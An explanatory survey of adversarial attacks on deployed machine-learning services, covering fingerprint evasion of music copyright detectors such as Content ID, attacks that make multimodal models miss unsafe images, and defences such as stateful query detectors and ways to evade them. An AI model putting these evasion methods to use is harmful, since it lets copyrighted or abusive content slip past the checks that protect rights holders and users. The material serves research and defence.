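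"Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems" gives three reasons to expect music copyright detection services to be vulnerable. Uploaded files reach the service without passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone, which cause many attacks on voice assistants to fail. Protected and unprotected works can also sound very similar. Finally, the service has to be cautious about reporting a match, because most uploads don't infringe copyright and a false match can block an innocent user.

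A larger catalogue requires a lower false-match rate. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) estimate in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a service with millions of works can tolerate at most one false match in ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, comparing each upload with a million works would produce a false match for about one upload in ten. A stricter matching threshold reduces these errors but also lets an attacker evade detection with smaller changes.

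### How audio fingerprinting works

An audio fingerprint is a compact description of a recording that should stay much the same when the recording becomes noisy or distorted. Content ID's method is secret, so Saadatpanah and colleagues worked from the one behind the song-recognition app Shazam, which Wang (2003), in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, describes. It has four steps:

1. **Spectrogram.** The software measures how much energy the recording has at each frequency and moment.
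2. **Peaks.** It keeps only points with more energy than their surroundings, because the strongest points are the most likely to survive noise and compression.
3. **Hashes.** It pairs each peak with several others in a nearby "target zone". Each pair becomes a hash, a single number that encodes the two frequencies and the time between them. The database stores every hash with its song and its position in the song.
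4. **Lookup.** The software computes the hashes of the unknown recording, finds the same hashes in the database, and subtracts their times in the recording from their times in each song. In a true match, many hashes give the same difference.

Suppose a recording has hashes at 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 seconds, and one song has the same hashes at 61.0, 62.5 and 64.0 seconds. All three differences are 60 seconds, so the recording probably starts a minute into the song. If another song has them at 12.0, 95.5 and 40.0 seconds, the differences are 11, 93 and 36 seconds, and the matches are probably coincidental.

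Pairs are far more distinctive than single peaks, but a pair survives only if both its peaks do. If each peak has a 30% chance of surviving, a pair has only a 9% chance. Pairing each peak with ten others makes up for this, because the chance that a peak survives along with at least one of its partners is 0.3 · (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 29%.

Wang reports that a heavily distorted 15-second sample can still match when only 1% to 2% of its hashes survive, so an attacker must destroy nearly all of the hashes to evade such a system.

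### Rewriting the method as a network

A gradient attack needs an output that changes smoothly with the input, but a peak is either present or absent. Saadatpanah and colleagues addressed this by rewriting the first two steps as a small neural network, with filters that come from formulas instead of training. The first layer smooths the waveform, which discourages abrupt changes that would be unlikely to transfer. The second computes the spectrogram φ(x). The network then marks each point that equals the largest value in its neighbourhood as a peak, producing a map ψ(x) with a 1 at every peak and a 0 everywhere else.

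If x is the altered recording and y the original, the simplest measure of their similarity is

J(x, y) = Σ φ(x) · ψ(x) · ψ(y)

This adds up the strengths of the peaks the two recordings share. In a white-box attack on their own network, the researchers removed 90% of the hashes by changing the waveform by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 99% took a change of 0.038.

The researchers describe these changes as unnoticeable, but they report no listening test and don't say whether a lookup would have failed. By Wang's figures, a song that kept 10% of its hashes might still be recognised. According to the University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems*, the researchers' own summary of the work, the number of hashes needed for a match depends on how the developer balances missed songs against false matches.

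Lowering J is easy because moving a peak by a single position is enough, but another system might treat the moved peak as the same one. For the transfer attack, the researchers therefore used a loss that requires larger movements. Around the position of each original peak, let A be the largest value of the altered spectrogram in a wide neighbourhood and B the largest in a narrow one. The penalty for that peak is

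max(0, c − (A − B))

where c is a chosen margin. Suppose c is 2. If the peak is still in place with a strength of 9, A and B are both 9 and the penalty is 2. If the attacker weakens the narrow neighbourhood to 6 while a value of 9 remains further out, A − B is 3 and the penalty is zero. The attacker uses gradient descent to reduce the total penalty within the perturbation limit, with a smoothed version of each maximum.

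### The tests on AudioTag and YouTube

In their 2019 preprint, Saadatpanah and colleagues tested 30-second fragments of two songs, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". The 2020 version used Billboard hits from the previous ten years, without saying how many. The attack fooled AudioTag on 90% of these songs and YouTube on 67%, with changes of the following size:

| Type of change | AudioTag: largest change (average) | YouTube: largest change (average) |
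|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 0.03 (0.02) | 0.10 (0.07) |
| "Remix" attack | 0.03 (0.02) | 0.10 (0.08) |
| Random noise | 0.12 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.19) |

The average is presumably a root mean square. All the figures are identical in both versions of the paper, although the songs differ. The researchers may have kept the same perturbation limits and counted how many of the new songs evaded detection, but they don't explain this.

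Fooling YouTube took a change more than three times as large as fooling AudioTag. The researchers describe the noise as "not easily noticeable" for AudioTag and "quite noticeable" for YouTube, although people could still recognise the songs immediately. A pure tone at full volume has a root mean square of about 0.35 on this scale. Even for a recording that loud, an average change of 0.07 would leave a signal-to-noise ratio of only 14 decibels, about the same as the average for the Occam attack on speech services.

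Random white noise had to be three to four times as strong as the attack to have the same effect, so the attack did more than drown out the song. However, white noise is a fairly weak comparison because it spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, including some that a fingerprint may hardly use. Noise with the same mix of frequencies as the attack would have been a better test.

Content ID's design is not public, so it is unclear what the YouTube result shows about neural networks. The researchers suspect that AudioTag works much like their surrogate model and that most commercial systems use trained networks. If Content ID uses one, the perturbation transferred between two very different kinds of system. The transfer is less surprising if Content ID compares peaks, as Shazam does.

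### Escaping a match and causing a false one

An attack that only tries to avoid a match is non-targeted. This is easier than a non-targeted attack on an ordinary classifier because the service can return "no match", so the altered song doesn't have to resemble anything else. A targeted attacker would want the service to match a recording to a particular work that the recording doesn't contain, for example to get a non-infringing video flagged.

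The "remix" attack comes closer to this second goal. It makes the fingerprint of the altered recording less like that of the original song x and more like that of a second song y, by minimising

J(x + δ, x) + λ · J_remix(x + δ, y)

Here δ is the perturbation, J is now the sum of the penalties above, J_remix is a similar loss that falls as the peaks line up with those of y, and λ sets how much the second song counts. The researchers added the second song mainly to make the perturbation sound more natural. They report that AudioTag and YouTube failed to recognise the original song, but they do not report that either service identified the second one. All their results on live services are therefore non-targeted.

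Causing a false match might be no harder than escaping detection. If 1% to 2% of the hashes are enough for a match, an attacker has to destroy about 98% of them to escape, but would only have to plant a small number, with the right timing, to cause a false match. The song's own hashes wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since Wang found that Shazam's method could identify several songs mixed together. Planting hashes quietly could still be difficult, because each new peak has to be stronger than the sound around it, and a cautious copyright service may require many more matching hashes.

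Some evidence comes from image fingerprints such as PDQ and PhotoDNA. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite black-box attacks on them that both escaped detection and forged matches with chosen images. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on Content ID.

### Adding instruments instead of noise

The size of a change to a recording poorly predicts how different it sounds. Turning up the volume, for example, changes every value in the recording but hardly affects its quality. In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) therefore asked volunteers to rate how different altered music sounded from the original, and trained a model to predict the ratings from changes in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. On their scale, 0.5 is nearly perfect, 2.5 means slight but noticeable noise, and 4 is very noisy.

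The attack adds instruments that play the song's own notes, taken from a digital score. The attacker divides the song where its timbre changes most and tries different volumes for up to seven instruments in each part. Splitting the total volume into ten equal steps gives 8,008 combinations, few enough to try them all. Among the combinations that evade a surrogate detector based on Shazam's method, the attacker picks the one with the lowest predicted rating. To set the surrogate's threshold for each genre, the researchers uploaded clips with different amounts of added music to YouTube and noted which ones it detected.

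The experiment used 32 hit songs from eight genres, with 240 clips for each of four methods uploaded to a private YouTube channel. At a success rate of 80%, the new attack, which adds instruments, had an average predicted rating of 2.53 (lower is better), compared with nearly 4 for the attack by Saadatpanah and colleagues and almost 5 for random noise. The predictions favour the new attack because it was designed to minimise them, but listeners also preferred it. For classical music, for example, 15 people who had not helped to train the prediction model gave it an average of 1.61 and the older attack 2.91.

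When listeners didn't know a song, and so had no original to compare it with, 81% of their answers in one group and 70% in another showed no clear sign that they had noticed anything wrong. All the participants were college students without musical expertise, so a musician might notice more.

The comparison also includes an independent replication, which is rare for attacks on commercial services. Duan and colleagues ran the original code of the 2020 attack and found that it could still get past YouTube, though it made the music very noisy. Crude changes also got some clips through. At a predicted rating of 2.5, the success rate was 20% for random changes to pitch, 16% for random changes to tempo and 31% for adding a randomly chosen instrument.

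When the researchers reported the problem, Google first classified it as an abuse risk. Google then noted that YouTube removes copyrighted material when the owner asks, and decided not to track the problem as a security bug. The attack seems to be the most recent one published against YouTube's detector, and YouTube may have changed the system since.

### Newer fingerprints

Recent research has made fingerprints much better at surviving ordinary distortions. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, started with MuQ, a large network already trained on music. They trained it further to give a song and a distorted copy of it similar fingerprints, and different songs different ones. Most of the researchers work for SoundPatrol, a company, and they compared their system with Dejavu, an open-source program that works like Shazam.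 For 1,000 ten-second clips and a database of 5,000 songs, the share of correct identifications was:

| Distortion | MuQ | Dejavu |
|---|---|---|
| Changed speed | 96% | 25% |
| Changed pitch | 94% | 91% |
| Background noise | 97% | 71% |
| High frequencies removed | 74% | 87% |
| Heavy compression by a neural network | 96% | 3% |
| Average of all eleven distortions | 88% | 49% |

MuQ had an advantage because its training included the same kinds of distortion as the test. Every test clip came from a song in the database, so the figures don't show how often the system would wrongly match an unknown song. Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, argue that unrealistic distortions in training weakened earlier neural fingerprints, and propose better training practices. *POLARIS* (2026) describes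 a new peak-based method that needs no training and chooses peaks by how much they stand out from their local background.

None of this shows that the new fingerprints resist an attacker, because random distortions are not aimed at a model's weaknesses as a gradient attack is. Singh and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work. Saadatpanah and colleagues expect neural fingerprints to be easier to attack than Shazam's, because standard gradient methods work on them directly. *MAIA* (2025) describes an attack on related systems, which classify music by genre or recognise cover versions. The attack finds the parts of a recording that matter most to the model and replaces them with newly generated music that contains the perturbation.

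## Why targeted attacks usually cost more, and when they do not

The table lists the main cases so far, with the number of queries needed to prepare each attack.

| System and attack | Live or local | Goal | Access | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's video labels, inserted pictures | Live | Targeted | Labels and scores | 26 to find the sampling rule, then none | 24 of 24 published tests |
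| I3D video classifier on UCF-101, V-BAD | Local | Targeted | Top label and score | 60,687 | 98% |
| I3D video classifier on UCF-101, V-BAD | Local | Non-targeted | Top label and score | 3,642 | 100% |
| Four video-language models, I2V-MLLM | Local | Non-targeted | None | 0 | 58% |
| Five video-language models, added harmful clips | Local | Omission | None | 0 | 76% to 100% |
| Speech services, Devil's Whisper | Live | Targeted | Transcript and confidence score | 1,500 per service | Nearly all commands on most services |
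| Speech services, Occam | Live | Targeted | Transcript | 30,000 | 100% |
| Speech services, ALIF | Live | Targeted | Transcript | 35 per candidate recording | 95.8% |
| Talentedsoft speaker recognition, FakeBob | Live | Targeted | Scores | Up to 2,500 on average | 100% |
| Perspective toxicity scores, TextBugger | Live | Lower score | Score | Not reported | 60.1% |
| Amazon sentiment labels (long reviews), TextBugger | Live | Either (two labels) | Score | Not reported | 100% |
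| Google Translate, one changed word | Live | Targeted | Translation | 4.5 million for the imitation, then 1 per attempt | 19% |
| AudioTag song recognition | Live | Non-targeted | None | 0 | 90% |
| YouTube's Content ID | Live | Non-targeted | None | 0 | 67% |

Only the two V-BAD rows in the table compare both goals on the same model and videos, and there the targeted attack took 17 times as many queries. The other video studies that tested both goals also found that targeted attacks needed more queries. Several targeted attacks in the table succeeded more often than the non-targeted attack on YouTube, but those rows also differ in the system, the perturbation limit and the rule for counting a success, so they don't isolate the effect of the goal.

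### Leaving one region or entering another

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. A non-targeted attacker only has to leave the region of the correct label, and can cross whichever boundary is nearest. A targeted attacker has to reach one particular region, which may be much farther away.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier gives three labels these scores:

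- A: 0
- B: x₁ − 1
- C: x₂ − 3

The classifier returns the label with the highest score. At (0, 0), the scores for A, B and C are 0, −1 and −3, so it returns A, the correct label. Raising x₁ just past 1 changes the label to B, while raising x₂ just past 3 changes it to C. If the attacker can move a distance of at most 2, a non-targeted attack can succeed, but an attack targeting C cannot.

With a limit of 4, the attacker can reach C, but has to choose the direction more carefully than a non-targeted attacker does. About 57% of all directions from (0, 0) lead to a wrong label within that distance, and only 18% lead to C. A targeted attack isn't always harder, though, because an attacker who wants B has the same shortest route as a non-targeted attacker.

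In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) varied a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along a model's gradient and one at random, and recorded the labels that five image classifiers gave across the resulting plane. Each classifier could return 1,000 labels but returned no more than 21 in the plane, so at least 97.9% of the labels were unreachable there, however far the attacker moved.

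This is only one photograph, but it fits another of their results. Attacks that took a single step along the gradient usually failed to produce the target label, even on the model used to compute the gradient, and larger steps didn't help. A targeted attacker usually has to keep changing direction, and in a black-box attack each new direction requires more queries. The changes to the input can also be more visible, as they were in the video attack by Wei and colleagues.

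### When the target's score is hidden

A service that returns only its top label and score helps a non-targeted attacker more than a targeted one. Suppose the three-label classifier converts its scores into percentages with softmax, which makes each label's percentage proportional to e raised to its score. At (0, 0), A gets 70.5%. Raising x₁ by 0.1 lowers this to 68.7%, while raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it only to 70.3%.

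A non-targeted attacker learns from this that changing x₁ is the faster way to leave the original class. An attacker who wants class C gets the same two numbers, but following them would lead to class B.

This is why Jiang and colleagues start V-BAD's targeted attack from a video that already has the target label. In our example, the attacker could start at (0, 5) and work back almost to (0, 3). The service keeps returning the target label along the way, but the attacker has to cover most of the distance between two unrelated inputs.

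BSCA uses a video model's scores to place patches that look like viewer comments scrolling across the screen. It cannot carry out targeted attacks, according to *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023), which presents a later, competing attack.

### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

Two models can have the same boundary around the correct class but assign different labels outside it. Suppose a second classifier swaps the formulas for B and C. It gives label A to the same inputs as the first classifier, so every non-targeted attack transfers. But no targeted attack transfers, because inputs that the first classifier labels B are labeled C by the second, and vice versa. For example, the point (1.5, 0) is B for the first classifier and C for the second.

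Real models are less extreme. Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five classifiers labelled correctly and gave each a target label with an unrelated meaning. Non-targeted perturbations computed on one model also fooled another model for between 61% and 95% of the photographs, depending on the pair. Targeted perturbations made the second model return the target label for at most 4% of them.

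They then computed each perturbation on four models at once and tested it on the fifth. The attacker tries to increase

P = Σ αᵢ · Jᵢ(x′)

where Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that model i gives the target label, and αᵢ is the model's weight, here 1/4. This raised the share of photographs that received the target label on the fifth model to between 11% and 46%. The non-targeted version fooled the fifth model at least 94% of the time, and did so with smaller changes, about 17 out of 255 compared with 30 (both are root mean squares).

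The average P can be high even if one model gives the target a low probability. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.7. This may be why some of the four models used to compute the perturbation also sometimes failed to return the target, with success rates as low as 63%.

In a test on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, targeted images caused mislabelling far more often than they produced a label close to the target. Of the 100 targeted images computed on four models, 76% received labels unrelated to the true one, but only 18% received labels close to the target. With a single surrogate model, these figures were 57% and 2%.

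Targeted transfer has since improved a great deal, at least for images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial multimodal models (language models that also accept images), including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack computes its perturbations without querying these models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes one perturbation per target, which an attacker can add to any image. The method's reported success rate on GPT-4o is 23.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method of this kind.

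### When the difference disappears

A targeted attack needs no search if the attacker controls what the system samples. Hosseini and colleagues inserted pictures into the frames that Google's video service sampled. They did not have to alter an image gradually until the classifier changed its decision, so getting the service to label a video as a plate of food was no harder than getting it to label one as a car. The same applies to hiding a second video behind a file's transparency values.

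Targeted and non-targeted attacks also have the same goal when a system has only two possible outputs. If an image is unsafe, the only wrong answer is "safe". Nie and colleagues tested such a case by asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. Their attack lowered the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The method steers an image toward a chosen scene, but here any change that hid the unsafe content would have counted as a success.

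Even when a classifier has only two outputs, making a safe image look unsafe is a separate attack from making an unsafe image look safe, and their success rates could be very different.

If the output is a score, the attacker tries to push it up or down. Success should mean moving the score across the threshold at which someone acts on it, because counting any wrong score would include a fall in toxicity from 89% to 88%. If a misspelling lowers a comment's score from 90% to 60%, the comment passes a filter that blocks everything above 80%, but not one that blocks everything above 50%. The misspelled insults, whose average Perspective score fell to 14%, would mostly have passed both filters.

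### Judging free text

A targeted speech attack usually succeeds only if the transcript matches the chosen phrase. A model that describes pictures can express the same meaning in many ways, so researchers need a looser rule. Nie and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the attack succeeded, as do Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. The attacked model describes the altered image and the target image separately, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.5.

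The judge's instructions are to ignore small differences in detail. Ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, so a partial match can count as a success. In one example from Nie and colleagues, the original image showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Gemini 3.1 described sheep in the back of a red Yamaha utility vehicle, which combines the two. Some other models called the picture surreal or manipulated, which might alert a reader.

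Wang and colleagues show how much the threshold matters by applying several to the results of their own attack:

| Similarity must exceed | Success rate on GPT-4o | Success rate on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the rate on GPT-4o drops to 20.6%. The threshold can also change which attack looks better. Of two earlier methods tested on GPT-4o, MPCAttack has a higher rate than M-Attack-v2 at a threshold of 0.5 (87.9% versus 83.9%) but a lower rate at 0.8 (38.3% versus 39.5%).

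A stricter threshold isn't necessarily more accurate, because two good descriptions of the same picture may differ. It would help to know how often two descriptions of an unaltered picture pass each threshold. If only half of such pairs exceeded 0.9, for example, a success rate of 20.6% would look much more serious.

Making a model leave out harmful content is easier than making it give a chosen description, because any answer that omits the content counts as a success. However, the model might also have left it out without an attack.

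### What makes success rates comparable

Results can differ widely even when two papers appear to run the same test. Nie et al. and Wang et al. both tested M-Attack-v2 on a model they call Gemini 3.1, using 1,000 image pairs from the same two public collections, a perturbation limit of 16 out of 255 and a similarity threshold of 0.5. Nie et al. report a success rate of 66.7%, while Wang et al. report 43.8%.

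Neither figure has to be wrong. Each team drew its own random sample of target images, and they may have used different surrogates, judges or versions of Gemini. Nie and colleagues specify that theirs was a preview of Flash-Lite, a smaller version. For readers to compare success rates, a paper needs to give at least:

- **The rule for success.** This includes whether labels close to the target count, and who or what judges free text. Clarifai's labels differed from those of the surrogates, so Liu and colleagues had to decide for themselves which ones were close enough.
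- **The choice of targets.** Liu and colleagues picked labels far from the true one by hand, while Jiang and colleagues chose at random. An attacker who can settle for the easiest target has less to do than either test suggests.
- **The perturbation limit.** On six commercial models, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 81.4% of the time with a limit of 16 out of 255, 67.3% with a limit of 12 and 47.7% with a limit of 8.
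- **The access and the queries.** The count should include queries used to train a surrogate, and the paper should say whether the average includes failed attempts.
- **The result without an attack.** GPT-5.5 already missed 23.7% of the unsafe images in the moderation test before anyone altered them. A test with random noise is also useful. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, random noise never produced the target label.
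- **The model's version and settings.** In a test of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high effort.

*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that researchers usually compare attacks at only one or a few settings, so an attack may seem to transfer better just because its settings allow a larger perturbation. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that perturbations below 2 out of 255 could fool the surrogate but transferred poorly, so they increased them to about 23. Testing each attack over a range of perturbation sizes would give a fairer comparison.

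### Difficulty and harm

Harder attacks aren't always more harmful. Making an image service label skiers as a dog may take many queries, but few people would gain anything from it. A hidden command that unlocks a door is also a targeted attack, and it could do serious damage even if it worked only once.

Many attackers only need the service to miss the correct answer. Someone uploading a copyrighted song doesn't care whether the detector finds no match or the wrong one, as long as the song stays online. Someone posting abuse doesn't need every comment to get through. At TextBugger's lowest transfer rate on Perspective, about 230 of every 1,000 abusive comments would get past the filter without any test queries.

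## What providers can do, and how far test results carry over to live services

A provider can return less information, charge more, process inputs unpredictably, retrain the model or watch for attacks in progress. Each measure takes away something that only some attacks need. Most published tests used image classifiers on the researchers' own computers, so they are only indirect evidence about video, speech and text services.

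### Hiding or altering the scores

Withholding confidence scores deprives an attacker of the values used to estimate gradients. Rounding the scores has a similar but weaker effect. If a service rounds to whole percentages, a change that raises the target's score from 20.1% to 20.4% appears to do nothing, so the attacker has to try larger changes.

Attacks that use only the service's final decision remain possible, although they took far more queries in the early image tests. The Occam and ALIF attacks on speech services needed only the transcript.

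A provider can also add random noise to the scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, point out that attackers can average the noise away. If the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of a tenth of a point. The attack still works, but it needs many more queries.

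Other defences distort the scores by a fixed rule, which averaging can't remove. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, examined one from 2022 called AAA. It changes the margin L, the gap between the scores of the top label and the runner-up, which a non-targeted attacker tries to reduce to zero. The simplest version of AAA reports

reported margin = 2 · ⌊L/τ⌋ · τ + τ − L

where τ is a fixed interval and ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who has made progress sees the margin grow and discards the change. But an attacker who suspects the trick can simply look for changes that make the reported margin grow.

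Fu and colleagues propose splitting each interval into narrow bands that alternate between two rules. Under one rule, the reported margin falls when the true margin falls, and under the other it rises. The attacker can't tell which rule applies to a given answer. They tested this on 1,000 images that a classifier had labelled correctly, with non-targeted attacks of up to 2,500 queries. The share of images that kept the correct label was:

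| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Random noise on the input | AAA, simplest version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard attack | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accepting a worse result | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues treat the 60.9% in the last row as the worst case for their defence. But the same tactic left 58.1% of the images correctly labelled with no defence, so the tactic is a weak attack, and a better one might do more damage. The defence never changes the top label, so it has no effect on decision-only attacks.

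Javeri and colleagues use the provider's main advantage, access to the real gradient. Their defence alters the scores to minimise the dot product of the true gradient and the gradient the attacker would estimate. If the true gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the estimated one is (−0.6, 0.2), the dot product is −0.4 and the attacker moves in exactly the wrong direction. The top label stays the same, and a limit on the total change keeps the scores roughly usable for honest customers. In tests on two image datasets, the defence reduced the success of four attacks without reducing accuracy.

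### Limits and prices

A rate limit slows an attack down. At 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 60,000 takes two months from one account, or six days from ten accounts. An attacker may also have to pay for each query:

| Queries | Video (one-minute clips) | Speech | Image labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $4 | $1.50 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $40 | $15 |
| 60,000 | $6,000 | $240 | $90 |

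The video column uses Google's current list price of ten cents a minute and ignores the 1,000 free minutes a month. The other two columns use older Google prices from the research papers. The first row is roughly what V-BAD needed for a non-targeted attack on the I3D video classifier with the Kinetics-400 videos, and the last row is roughly what it needed for a targeted attack on the same model.

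These prices would discourage someone from making a single video clip for fun, but not a criminal with a valuable target. Raising them would also hurt honest customers, who may send far more queries than an attacker. Neither prices nor rate limits affect zero-query attacks.

### Queries that raise an alarm

The price per query can be a small part of the real cost. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider systems that look for forbidden content. If a platform catches an upload, it may suspend the account, while an upload that passes costs the attacker almost nothing. They therefore propose measuring an attack by

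cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the ordinary cost of one, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags as forbidden, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flag.

Researchers counted the queries that would be flagged in five decision-only attacks on an image classifier, treating the correct label as the forbidden one. At least half were flagged in every attack. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack, took a median of 3,591 queries, 1,789 of them flagged. RayS took 328, with 244 flagged. If each query costs 0.15 cents and each flag costs the attacker another $1 in lost accounts, the flags raise the cost of RayS from 49 cents to about $244, and that of HopSkipJump from $5.39 to about $1,794.

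Attackers can also reduce how many of their queries are flagged. Many decision-only attacks search along a line between two images for the point where the label changes. With 1,000 possible points, halving the range each time takes about ten queries, around five of which are flagged. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves one point at a time may need up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues built attacks that use more harmless queries in this way, which reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of the RayS attack also evaded a commercial detector of unsuitable images, and the original RayS raised 2.2 times as many flags.

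Avoiding flags can take too many extra queries to be worthwhile. A modified version of HopSkipJump reduced flags by a factor of at most 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless queries, which makes sense only if a flag is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query.

The argument applies best to platforms that punish users. Someone who pays for an image-labelling service can submit a picture of a rifle as often as they like, because the service only labels what the picture shows. An attacker could develop an input on a paid service and send only the finished version to the platform, much as the speech researchers prepared recordings for voice assistants. The attack would work only if the two systems make similar mistakes.

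### Random processing and robust training

Hosseini and colleagues proposed random frame sampling as a defence against inserted pictures, but could test it only indirectly on Google's video service. A provider can apply the same idea to any input by adding a little random noise before the model processes it. The answers to two nearly identical queries then differ partly by chance, which hides the effect of the attacker's change. In the table above, this defence kept just over half of the images correctly labelled whatever the attacker's tactic. But it also lost 4.2% of the correct labels when there was no attack, which is a large loss for a service whose customers are mostly honest. Cleaning the input did little for the video-language models, because the harmful clips contained no perturbation to remove.

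Robust training changes the model itself. The usual method, adversarial training, looks for model parameters θ that minimise the average over the training data of

max loss(f_θ(x + δ), y), for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a training input, y its correct label and δ a perturbation within the limit ε. Because of the maximum, the developer has to attack every training example and then train the model to resist the result. If each attack takes ten gradient computations, training on each example takes about eleven instead of one. Fu and colleagues describe three drawbacks: training takes a lot of computation, accuracy on ordinary inputs is lower, and protection is often weak against kinds of attack not used in training.

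Robust training is the only one of these defences that also makes zero-query perturbations harder to use, but it does not protect against pictures inserted into the sampled frames of a video.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

An attacker who refines an input step by step sends the service many nearly identical queries, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore proposed storing past queries and looking for suspicious similarities, so that the provider can catch the attack while it is under way.

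Comparing every new image with millions of old ones takes too long, however. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, solved this with short fingerprints, which a provider can look up quickly. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, Blacklight works as follows:

1. **Coarser values.** It rounds each brightness value, on a scale of 0 to 255, to steps of 50. Most small perturbations disappear.
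2. **Windows.** It puts all 3,072 values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. **Hashes.** It combines the contents of each window with a secret random value and turns the result into a number with a one-way hash function, which nobody can practically reverse. The top 50 numbers in numerical order form the fingerprint.
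4. **Comparison.** If more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of an earlier image, Blacklight flags the query.

If the attacker changes one value enough to move it to another step, this affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows and, on average, only about 0.3 of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint. To avoid a match, the attacker would have to alter about half of the windows, which takes at least 76 well-spaced changes. The new image would also have to differ this much from every earlier query while staying close enough to the original to count as a success.

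Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers, with 50 or 100 starting images for each combination. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although one slower attack took 19 to 48. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images caused a false alarm. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This last result is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because in seven of the 20 combinations fewer than half of the attacks succeeded within that limit even without a defence.

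The researchers also tried to evade their own system. Blacklight clears its memory regularly to save space, so an attacker could stop at every rejection and continue after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack would take about three years. Blacklight also detected every successful attack that added noise to the queries or shifted and rotated the images.

Later adaptive attacks nevertheless defeated detectors of this kind, as *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports.

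Newer detectors look at more than the closest earlier query. The method in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the resulting network. An attack tends to form a tree, because the attacker tries many variations around one point, then moves to another and repeats the process. Harmless queries don't form this pattern. In tests on image classifiers, a strong adaptive attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this method, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The new method's false positive rate was 0.04%.

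Surveillance cameras are a harder case, because they produce long runs of nearly identical frames without any attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), which also presents a new way to evade Blacklight, adds a second check for this. Once the detector has found a group of similar queries, it examines how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores should depend on one another, whereas the researchers expect the scores of harmless frames to be independent. This seems optimistic for a slow-moving scene, where one frame's scores would probably predict the next frame's quite well.

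Lee and colleagues report that their method detected all the attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. Other leading detectors reached 97% and 42%. Even 6% could be too high in practice, because if one in 1,000 sequences of queries were an attack, the provider would get about 60 false alarms for every real attack. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attackers but also flags more customers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive the upper limits this trade-off places on how many attacks a broad class of detectors can catch.

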